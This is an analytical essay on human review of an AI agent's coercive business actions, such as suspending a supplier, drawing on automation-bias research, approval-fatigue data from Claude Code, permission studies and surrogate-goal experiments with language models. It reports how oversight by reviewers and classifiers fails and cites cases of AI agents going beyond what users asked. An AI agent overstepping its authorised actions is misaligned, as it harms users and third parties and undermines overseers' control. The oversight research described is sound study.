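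The principle applies only partly to a reviewer. A firm could forbid her to change a decision in response to a threat, and tell its partners about the rule. But a violation would be harder to detect than a ransom payment. A family that pays a ransom has to move money, which the authorities can sometimes trace, while a frightened reviewer only has to say no and can always claim that she thought the suspension was a bad idea.

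Schelling also stressed that being unreachable or unable to comply helps a threatened person only if the threatener knows about it before making the threat. His examples include trucks with signs saying that the driver can't control the alarm and locks, and a Yale rule that stopped instructors from changing a recorded grade. These measures protect the driver and the instructor by making it pointless to threaten them.

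A two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires two authorized people to act together, so a spy who bribes or threatens one officer still can't launch a missile. Schelling thought that assigning watchmen and police officers to random pairs likewise protected them from threats and limited bribery. In the United States, the rule covers the crews who carry out a launch order but not the president, who can give the order alone.

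There seem to be no public figures on how many bribes or threats two-person rules have prevented, and those that nobody attempts leave no record. The rule also makes a launch easier to block, because two officers must agree to it and an enemy needs to stop only one of them. Governments accept this because they consider an unauthorized launch worse than a failed one. A firm that worries more about wrongful suspensions than missed ones could reason the same way.

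### What protection costs

A sign-off requirement needs a named reviewer, but the firm could give the name to its auditors and tell the partner only that a person will decide. This would make it harder for the partner to threaten or bribe the reviewer, but the partner also couldn't tell whether she had read its reply, or whether anyone was reviewing the case at all. An auditor could restore some accountability by later checking a sample of decisions. Withholding her name from the partner doesn't stop pressure from the firm's own managers, who know who she is.

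Rotation needs less secrecy, because the partner can know all five members of a panel as long as it doesn't know which of them will decide its case. If it picks one at random to pressure, and pressure works half the time, it succeeds in only one case in ten. That is well below the 39 per cent needed to change its choice in the earlier example, so the partner accepts the terms. To do better, it would have to threaten all five, which would take more effort and make it more likely that someone reports it. But a rotating reviewer won't know the partner as well as the head of sales does, and may rely more on the agent's summary.

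The Brazilian state of Santa Catarina has announced an organized crime court with five anonymous judges and more than 2,000 cases, according to Brazil Counsel's *Anonymous Judges Take the Bench in Brazil* (2025). With so few judges, a gang might be able to threaten all of them. Mexico has written anonymous judges into its constitution, but the Wilson Center's *Blind Justice Always Has a Face* argues that the measure doesn't address the risks to judges.

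When several reviewers decide the same case, the voting rule determines whether an attacker can more easily force an approval or a refusal. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of controlling any one reviewer, independently of the others. If two reviewers must both approve, the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of forcing an approval, which requires controlling both, and a 19 per cent chance of forcing a refusal, which requires controlling only one. With three reviewers and a majority vote, the chance is about 3 per cent for each outcome. However, three people take longer to reach than one, and a single forged document could deceive them all.

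The firm's managers would find it harder to pressure an outside body, such as an arbitrator whom both sides accept. Schelling imagined institutions whose success would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating, so nobody could sway them in any single case. An arbitrator with a similar reputation would lose future business by giving in to one partner. But an arbitrator would charge for each decision and need access to confidential letters, and might be too slow in an urgent case.

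Whatever structure it chooses, the firm must give reviewers a safe way to report pressure. Ditz and colleagues recommend training people to recognize and report it, but leave it to future research to test how well such measures work. The firm could also pass a case to another reviewer whenever someone threatens the first one, so that the threat gains nothing. But a partner facing a strict reviewer could then threaten her to get a different one. The firm could prevent this by choosing the replacement from its strictest reviewers, though a rival that wanted the partner suspended might then send a threat in the partner's name.

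## Automation bias and how closely reviewers check

Even if nobody pressures the head of sales, she may approve a suspension just because the agent recommended it. Psychologists who study automation bias distinguish errors of commission, where people follow a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss something because the machine didn't flag it.

Suppose the partner accepts the new terms, but the agent misreads the email as a refusal and the head of sales approves the suspension. She has made an error of commission. Now suppose the partner refuses but offers to sign if the firm delays the price rise by a month, and the agent's summary leaves out the offer. If she approves the suspension without opening the email, she makes an error of omission.

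A sign-off requirement gives the reviewer a chance to avoid both errors only when the agent sends a request. If the agent fails to recognise an action as coercive, it won't send one, and the reviewer will have no chance to refuse.

### Early experiments in simulated cockpits

Much of the early research concerned aircraft, because airlines were installing computers that warned pilots of problems and told them what to do. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map.

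Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without one missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, and only one student followed none of the six. The aid still raised overall performance from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89, because it was usually right. A firm could see the same pattern if its agent handled most disputes well and its reviewer missed most of the agent's mistakes.

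Pilots made the same kind of error in simulated flights, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Before the flights, the researchers reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. When the computer then gave a false fire warning, nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Afterwards the same pilots wrote that such a warning was not enough by itself to diagnose a fire. A firm therefore can't rely on its reviewers' own accounts of how carefully they check.

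Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. On average, they followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Working in pairs made no difference, nor did telling students that they must check every instruction or adding the word "Verify" to each one. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them beforehand followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with the standard training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

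In another study, 70 students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. The researchers told them how reliable each source was. The students generally believed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably not looked at the gauges, rather than looking at them and trusting the computer more. If so, the firm should put the partner's own email on the same screen as the agent's request, so the reviewer doesn't have to find it.

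### Identifying aircraft and missile attacks

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied reliance on AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

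Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI system, the chance of changing an answer was about 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A reviewer who has used AI a little may therefore rely on it more than a novice would. The advice was often right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake, and these figures measure reliance more than bias.

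In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores, they estimate that the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18 per cent. Military training may explain the difference, although the two surveys took place three years apart.

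Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of all trials. If reviewers rejected correct advice that often, they would block many warranted punishments. But the figure probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The 702 people each completed five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each round, which should produce about 1,560 trials with AI advice. The analysis of the public sample covers 1,592 trials, so it can't have been limited to cases where the person and the AI disagreed.

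An experiment in an undergraduate thesis came closer to the decision a reviewer faces. Its 113 participants considered five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. They had under two minutes per crisis to decide whether to launch a nuclear first strike. In the last crisis the indicators looked mild, but some participants also saw what they believed was an AI assessment. It put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

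Among participants whose AI system had been reliable in the first four crises, 31 per cent launched, compared with 9 per cent of participants who received no AI advice. The rate was also 9 per cent among participants who had seen the AI system make an obvious mistake earlier, which suggests that a single visible failure can make people check again. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and none received the same advice from a human, so they may have been trusting advice in general rather than AI in particular.

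### Petrov, the Patriot battery and the Vincennes

That experiment imitated an event in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, treats it as one of the two most prominent incidents of its kind. The officer on duty was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. According to a World Economic Forum account (2018), his screen read "high reliability", but he phoned his superiors and told them it was a false alarm. The system then reported more launches.

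Petrov had reasons for doubt that didn't come from the machine. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that he thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and that he knew the system was new and relatively untested. Similarly, a head of sales who has dealt with the partner for years may suspect a mistake if the agent reports that the partner, though desperate for parts, has refused the terms without explanation. An outside reviewer who sees only the request would have less reason to suspect one.

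Relying on reviewers to behave like Petrov would be a mistake. He is famous because he was right, and one case can't show how often officers in his position would have passed on the alarm. He was also deciding what to report, and others would have had to order any retaliation.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had misclassified the aircraft as an enemy missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe this and a second Patriot accident that year as a chain of human and machine failures. The failures began with an error in an automated aid, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made them worse.

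An organisation's procedures can produce the effects of automation bias even if the reviewer is careful. Suppose the firm tells the head of sales to approve every suspension unless she finds an error within ten minutes. If she approves a mistaken one, she may only have been following instructions.

People can also do harm by distrusting a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A sign-off requirement would not have helped, because it does not stop people from acting against a machine's advice.

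Both crews believed they were under attack and had very little time. Punishing a customer can usually wait, so a reviewer at the firm has a better chance of noticing a mistake than the crews did, if she uses the time.

### Approvals in Claude Code

The largest recent test of how people review an AI agent's actions comes from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can run commands on a programmer's computer and traditionally asked the user to approve many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93 per cent.

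A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because if 97 per cent of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent. To find out what users would do with a dangerous command, a research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

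The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. They blocked it about 17 per cent of the time early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue therefore seems to have lowered the rate, but testers who had seen few requests still missed the command about five times in six.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, a separate AI system that decides whether to allow an action. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that it missed. In this test, requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

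Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since it sells Claude Code, built the classifier, and published the data to justify making automated approval the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad command couldn't hurt them, which may have made them less careful than programmers protecting their own work. But Anthropic found a similar difference in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

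In the earlier post, Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It could make the same mistake about a coercive action if a business had told its agent to "be firm". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

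### Independent studies of agent approvals

Researchers outside Anthropic have found similar problems, though with less extreme numbers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble between AI agents and users' files, and found that human review contributed to 105. It attributes 80 of these to users who had let the agent act without asking, often because they were tired of answering hundreds of requests. In 31, the request showed a command without its effects, so the user couldn't tell what they were approving.

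Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the display matters. Their 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send that. The request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

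When the volunteers saw only a short description of the action, they approved 55 per cent of the forbidden requests. The rate fell to 32.5 per cent when they also saw the exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, and to 24.2 per cent when the display linked the relevant log entries and stated their combined effect. Approval of legitimate requests fell much less, from 91.7 to 85.8 per cent. The typical decision took 33 seconds with the linked display and 16 with the short description.

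Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the further gain from linking the entries could be due to chance. Half of the requests in the study were forbidden, a much higher share than a real reviewer would expect, and this may have made the volunteers more alert.

A sign-off requirement for coercive actions relies on people checking more carefully when they get fewer requests. Some AI companies make the same assumption. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants agents to send only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a human, and that Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core weakness.

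Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people with no professional software background supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group received a separate approval request for every action. Another group first wrote rules for kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, telling the agent whether to allow them, ask first or never take them. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 11.

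In the group with fewer requests, about 60 per cent of the excessive actions went through, compared with about 40 per cent in the group that had to approve every action. The participants who wrote rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The two designs differed in several ways, so Yan can't tell what caused the difference in results. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger.

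A firm should also be careful about what it infers from a reviewer's past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. If the head of sales has approved 30 suspensions in a row, the firm shouldn't conclude that she would be happy for the agent to carry out the next one without her approval.

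### From coding commands to coercive actions

Suspending a business partner is a rarer and more serious decision than running a command. A reviewer who gets one such request a month won't have dozens to check in an afternoon. She may also treat it differently because she understands its consequences. Claude Code's users rejected 3 per cent of requests to run a command, but 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may have rejected many of those plans because they preferred a different approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous one.

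Reviewers may not check carefully even when the stakes are high. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the simulator were making a serious decision in their own profession. Rare requests also give a reviewer little practice, and she may stop expecting mistakes if the agent has been right for two years. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

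The reviewer may also have less to check against than the participants in these experiments did. The students had gauges they knew to be accurate, and the volunteers with the best display saw records that didn't depend on the agent's account of its actions. A head of sales who gets only the agent's summary of an email exchange has no independent source to check it against. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. The firm could similarly hide the agent's recommendation until the reviewer had read the partner's emails and formed a view.

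None of these experiments made the reviewer angry at the person who would suffer from an approval. A reviewer who already resents the partner will probably be quicker to believe that it has refused and less inclined to phone to check. Anger would then raise the rates of both warranted and mistaken approvals. A reviewer who likes the partner may check more carefully but may also let real refusals go unpunished.

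She may also feel less responsible than someone acting alone. In the 1999 experiment, students who said that the aid had let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, though they answered afterward and some may have been explaining their errors to themselves. Aviation Today relates the finding to research showing that people make less effort in a group than alone, such as by clapping more quietly. At the firm, the agent has already recommended and drafted the suspension, so the head of sales may feel that she is only confirming the agent's decision.

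Who a mistake harms also matters. A programmer who approves a bad command may lose their own files, but a reviewer who approves a wrongful suspension mostly harms the partner, so she has less reason to be careful unless the firm holds her to account. She may even gain from approving if she gets a bonus for each partner that signs the new terms. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends against giving the reviewer's job to anyone who benefits from the approval.

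Adding a second reviewer won't necessarily make the checking more careful. The earlier calculation for three reviewers assumed that each judged the case independently, but Skitka's pairs followed as many wrong instructions as students working alone. Her pairs watched the same screen, and only one of them pressed the buttons while the other also had arithmetic problems to solve. A firm might do better if its reviewers read the partner's emails separately and recorded their decisions before talking to each other.

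### Whether both objections can be right

The objection from automation bias conflicts with the objection that sign-off weakens deterrence. If the head of sales approves almost everything, a partner that refuses to comply is almost as likely to lose its access as it would be without her review. The threat stays credible, but partners that the agent wrongly accuses get little protection. If she often withholds approval, more of those partners keep their access, but the threat loses credibility. A critic who makes both objections has to explain how the same reviewer could approve the agent's requests too readily and also reject them too often.

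The table below makes a rough comparison by applying the approval rates that Hossain and colleagues measured to the earlier example. In that example, the agent wrongly reports 20 per cent of acceptances as refusals, and the partner accepts only if accepting reduces its expected harm from suspension by more than 5.

| What the reviewer sees | Legitimate requests approved | Forbidden requests approved | Reduction in expected harm from accepting | Accepting partners suspended |
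|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | – | – | 7.0 | 20% |
| Short description | 91.7% | 55.0% | 7.2 | 11.0% |
| Exact details | 90.0% | 43.3% | 7.2 | 8.7% |
| Full log and instructions | 87.5% | 32.5% | 7.2 | 6.5% |
| Linked log | 85.8% | 24.2% | 7.2 | 4.8% |

At these rates, neither objection succeeds completely. Any of these reviewers makes the threat slightly stronger than it would be without one, as did the earlier reviewer who screens out errors. Even a reviewer who sees only a short description almost halves the number of wrongful suspensions. But if the reviewer approved mistaken requests as often as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, about 17 per cent of accepting partners would still lose their access, and the objection from automation bias would be mostly right.

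These rates come from studies of office tasks and coding, none of which involved threatening or punishing anyone. The table shows how the two rates combine, but a firm would need to measure its own rates.

Both objections can be true for a while if partners wrongly expect the reviewer to be lenient. Once they know how she actually handles requests, both can be fully true only if she refuses warranted requests and also approves mistaken ones.

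This could happen without any ill will. A partner that has really refused expects a suspension, so it phones the head of sales, explains its difficulties and perhaps threatens to sue, and she rejects the suspension. A partner that has accepted thinks the matter is settled, so it doesn't call. If the agent wrongly reports that this partner refused, the head of sales has heard nothing to contradict the report, and she approves the suspension.

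Suppose she therefore approves 50 per cent of the warranted requests and 80 per cent of the mistaken ones. In the example above, accepting the terms would reduce the partner's expected harm by only 2.9, so the partner would refuse, and the agent would carry out 45 per cent of its threats. If the harm from losing access varies evenly from 0 to 20 across partners, as in an earlier example, the average harm per threat is 3.76, compared with 2.89 without a reviewer. The firm's average gain per threat falls from 2.31 to a small loss. Both sides are worse off than without a reviewer, unless the firm stops making threats.

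None of the studies described here found this pattern. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved legitimate requests far more often than forbidden ones with every display. But the volunteers never heard from anyone affected by their decisions, so the experiment couldn't have detected whether reviewers treat partners who complain differently from those who don't. A firm can guard against this pattern by requiring the reviewer to contact the partner before every approval, which helps partners who don't know they are in trouble.

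The firm could test its own reviewer for the problem by planting false requests among the real ones, a method that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends for testing human oversight. The ordering system would have to ignore any approval of a planted request, as in Anthropic's study. The firm would also need to investigate some of the requests she refused, because planted requests measure only how often she approves mistaken ones.

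A firm with few disputes would learn slowly from these tests. If the reviewer approved 4 of 20 planted requests, her true rate of mistaken approval could plausibly be from about 6 to 44 per cent. The tests might still be worth running because they could make her more cautious. In the thesis experiment, people who had seen the AI system fail once were no more likely to launch than people who had no AI advice.

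## Deciding before the threat, before the act, or by veto

A firm that wants a human to decide about suspensions must also choose when that person decides. In the supply dispute, the head of sales could approve the threat on Monday, before the agent sends it, or approve the suspension on Friday, after the partner refuses. The agent could also announce on Friday that it will suspend the partner on Saturday unless she vetoes it. Or she could approve the threat on Monday and check only whether the partner really refused on Friday.

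### Approving the threat before the agent makes it

On Monday the head of sales knows what the agent wants to demand and what it would do after a refusal, but not how the partner will reply. If she doesn't answer the request, the agent makes no threat and the existing terms stay in place.

Stopping a reckless threat does the firm the least harm at this point. If the reviewer says no on Monday, the firm loses a chance at better terms, whereas saying no on Friday also shows the partner that the firm was bluffing. Once the reviewer has approved the threat, the agent carries it out without asking her again, so she isn't tempted a second time to back down. The partner therefore has as much reason to believe the threat as if the firm had no reviewer.

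People may also be stricter when they decide in advance. Before the simulated day in Yan's experiment, participants said how they would want an agent to handle various actions. Those who went on to write their own rules later approved 24 of the 56 requests they received for excessive actions that they had said an agent should never take. Similarly, a head of sales might approve a suspension on a tense Friday that she would have ruled out on Monday.

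If the approver decides before the agent sends the threat, the partner has little to gain from pressuring her. It can't pressure her about a threat it hasn't heard of, and once the agent has sent the threat, she can't stop the suspension. A rival that wants the firm to lose the partner could still push her to approve the threat.

However, she can't catch mistakes that the agent makes later. In the earlier example, the agent wrongly reports 20 per cent of acceptances as refusals, and all those partners would lose access. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out more generally that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in its details. The agent might, for instance, suspend the wrong account.

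In the experiment *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), participants used an AI assistant for tasks such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Some could edit the assistant's plan, some could check each action before it happened, and others could do both or neither. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a design guide that draws on the results, concludes that people helped far more by checking actions than by editing plans. Wrong plans stated confidently sometimes misled them, and some people introduced new errors while editing. Nobody in those tasks was trying to predict what the human would do, so the experiment did not test the credibility of threats.

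The main objection to early approval is that the reviewer can't foresee the circumstances. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the partner will have started supplying a hospital by Friday, in which case a suspension would cost the firm 20 instead of 2. The average cost of carrying out the threat rises to 3.8, so the firm should make the threat only if the partner is at least 43 per cent likely to yield, compared with 29 per cent before.

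The problem is worse for deterrence than for compellence. A warning against reselling parts might stand for years, and much more can change in that time than between Monday and Friday. An approval should therefore expire, and the firm should ask the reviewer to reapprove any threat it wants to leave in place.

### Approving the act after a refusal

By Friday evening the head of sales can read the partner's reply, including any counteroffer, and knows whether a hospital now depends on the partner. If she doesn't answer, the partner keeps its access. She is in the best position to catch the agent's mistakes and a threat that has become unwise.

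Companies that sell AI agents often have a person decide just before the act. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's Operator asks users to confirm actions with real-world consequences. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand control back to a person, who may change the details before the action goes ahead. The head of sales could use such a feature to block only new orders and let existing ones ship.

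But the threat is also least credible here, because by the time she decides, a suspension can no longer win the firm anything. The partner also gains most from pressuring her at this point, since it knows when she will decide and that she can say no for any reason.

### A delay in which a human may veto

Suppose that on Friday evening the agent tells both the partner and the head of sales that it will suspend the partner's access at six on Saturday unless the head of sales cancels. She has the same information as when she approves the act, but if she does nothing, the suspension goes ahead. A veto therefore doesn't satisfy a sign-off requirement, which treats silence as refusal.

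Yan suggests a short countdown of this kind for reversible actions. A suspension is only partly reversible, because the partner can't recover the orders it loses while suspended. If the head of sales doesn't read the notice until Monday, she has notification rather than control, in the terms of *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*.

A delay does help with mistakes if the agent warns the partner too, because a partner that had accepted could resend its acceptance. But a partner that had refused would get another day to change its mind, so partners would soon treat Saturday as the real deadline.

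A veto also changes who gains from making the reviewer unreachable. Flooding her inbox would block a suspension that needs her approval, but a rival could use the same tactic to push through one that takes effect unless she cancels it. The firm could start the countdown only when she opens the notice, borrowing from the "watch mode" in OpenAI's Operator, which requires active human supervision on sensitive sites such as email.

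### Checking only whether the partner refused

The remaining arrangement is meant to combine the credibility of early approval with a later check for mistakes. The head of sales can reject the threat on Monday. If she approves it, she must approve the suspension on Friday if the partner refused and block it if the partner accepted. She can no longer decide based on whether she thinks a suspension is wise. The aim is a high warranted approval rate, *w*, and a low mistaken approval rate, *m*.

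The table compares the four arrangements using the earlier example, in which the partner accepts only if accepting reduces its expected harm by more than 5. The comparison uses three assumptions about the head of sales. She is reluctant and, when free to decide, approves half of the warranted requests and a tenth of the mistaken ones. She reads only half of the veto notices in time. If she only had to check the facts, she would do as well as the earlier reviewer who screens out errors.

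| When the human decides | *w* | *m* | Reduction in expected harm from accepting | Partner's choice | Executed threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the threat only | 1 | 1 | 7.00 | Accepts | 20% |
| After a refusal, with full discretion | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.30 | Refuses | 45% |
| By veto | 0.75 | 0.55 | 5.65 | Accepts | 11% |
| Before the threat, then on the facts only | 0.95 | 0.2 | 8.15 | Accepts | 4% |

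The veto keeps the threat credible here only because she misses half the notices. If she read them all, her veto would produce the same results as full discretion. The last row looks best, but its results depend on her answering the factual question honestly.

She has a reason not to, because on Friday the firm still saves 2 by dropping the threat. She isn't allowed to say that the suspension is a bad idea, but she can say that the partner never clearly refused. Similarly, juries are supposed to decide what happened but sometimes acquit defendants they believe are guilty.

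A vague condition makes this easy. If the partner writes that it can't accept the terms "as they stand", she could honestly read this as a refusal or as a request to keep talking. The firm could instead make the condition that no signed acceptance has arrived by six on Friday. That leaves little to interpret, but a partner that accepted by phone would lose its access unless the firm had explained the rule beforehand.

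Somebody also has to hold her to the rule. Her managers are a poor choice because a false answer saves the firm money, so they may welcome one. The partner would then have to wonder whether they would discipline her, much as it would wonder whether they would carry out the threat. An outside arbitrator with no share in the firm's profits would be more convincing. Soviet commanders had a similar worry about Perimeter's duty officers, who were also supposed to act on an authorization given earlier.

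She doesn't have to follow the rule perfectly. She might, for example, approve a fifth of the mistaken requests. In that case, a partner that would lose 10 accepts if she approves more than 60 per cent of the warranted ones, while a partner that would lose 6 accepts only if she approves more than 97 per cent. The arrangement can therefore work despite some cheating when the threatened harm is much larger than the demand, but it can tolerate very little when the two are close.

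Whether partners would believe in the rule depends partly on what they can observe. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that are verifiable after the fact, meaning others can detect a breach by watching what the players do. Partners can partly verify the head of sales's promise this way, since each knows whether it refused and whether it kept its access.

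But only wrongful suspensions will draw loud complaints, since a partner that she wrongly spares has no reason to complain. If her managers hear only about wrongful suspensions, she will learn to find doubts in every refusal, and *w* will fall. An auditor could correct for this by publishing how many partners refused each year and how many of them the firm suspended. Even then, if the firm's threats usually worked, there would be few refusals to report, and partners would have little evidence of whether it carries out its threats.

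A factual question is easier to delegate. The firm needs someone senior to decide whether to threaten a partner, but any trained employee can check for a signed acceptance. If five employees can do this and each is free half the time, at least one will be free about 97 per cent of the time, provided their absences are unrelated. The firm can then block a suspension whenever nobody replies, without losing much credibility. Pressuring an employee also becomes riskier for the partner, who has to ask them to lie about a documented fact. A forged acceptance could still fool the employee.

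Because the question is narrow, the reviewer also can't act on what she has learned since Monday. She has to approve the suspension even if the partner now supplies a hospital. The firm could let its owner stop a suspension in an emergency. If the owner did so after one in twenty of the refusals the reviewer confirmed, accepting would reduce the partner's expected harm by about 7.7 instead of 8.15, and the partner would still accept. But the list of emergencies would have to be short, or partners would spend Friday trying to qualify for an exception.

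### Committing to a fair split

Even without a reviewer, bargainers can also reduce the harm from threats. Clifton describes an agent that commits to carrying out a threat only if the other side refuses a particular split of what they are bargaining over.

Suppose the firm and the partner both claim a refund worth 5. Each can commit to punishing the other unless it gives up the whole refund. If only one side commits, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If neither commits, they get 2.5 each, and if both do, they punish each other and each loses 10. This game has an equilibrium in which each side commits 20 per cent of the time and gains 2 on average. Any split that gives each side more than 2 would be better for both. If each commits to punishing the other only for refusing an equal split, both get 2.5 and neither carries out a threat.

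Clifton warns that this method is brittle. If the firm insists on 2.8 and the partner on 2.6, their demands add up to more than 5 and both carry out their threats. He suggests they could commit to a bargaining procedure, such as taking turns to make offers, instead of a single number.

The two sides may also disagree about what would happen without a deal. A firm that expects the partner to back down expects to get 5, so it has no reason to accept 2.5. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies agreements that avoid this problem. A safe Pareto improvement changes a game so that no player ends up worse off, and some may end up better off, however they would have played the original.

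In one example, two players in a game of chicken agree to play a substitute game with the same incentives but better payoffs. If they crash, each loses 2 instead of 9. If only one swerves, the other still gets 5, and the one who swerves gets 3 instead of 1. Since the incentives are the same, each player should expect the other to behave as before, so they can agree to the change without agreeing on who would have won. But they need a way to make the agreement binding.

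### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal can achieve a safe Pareto improvement by changing what one side's agent cares about. The partner might give its agent the goal of preventing the firm from burning the firm's own money, and make the agent care about this as much as it cares about keeping access. The firm can then threaten to burn money instead. The partner's agent gives in to this threat as often as it would have given in to the original one, but when it refuses, the firm burns its own money and the partner's business carries on.

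In Clifton's threat game, if the threatener carries out the original threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. If it carries out the surrogate threat instead, the target loses nothing and the threatener loses 1.9, so the threatener slightly prefers the surrogate. The combined loss falls from 12 to 1.9. The target still loses 5 whenever its agent gives in, because a surrogate goal makes executed threats harmless to the target without making coercion less profitable.

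For this to work, the firm must believe the agent cares about the burnt money. If the partner's owner can overrule the agent, she will tell it to let the firm burn as much money as it likes, and the firm will go back to threatening the partner's access.

Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments (DiGiovanni, 2026, *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*). An agent that already expects threats against it to be harmless might demand more, which would give the other side less reason to cooperate.

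### Testing surrogate goals in language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports what appear to be the first experiments on the idea. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and then corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, which the model should ignore.

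They tried four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- A three-step method asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
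- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

The separate conversations matter because the model deciding whether to give in is never told that the real threat was only to burn money. If it were told, it might refuse more often, for the same reason the partner's owner would.

Oesterheld and colleagues compared how often each model gave in to a surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step method was nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The simple prompt also changed how models responded to ordinary threats, while the other methods left those responses almost unchanged.

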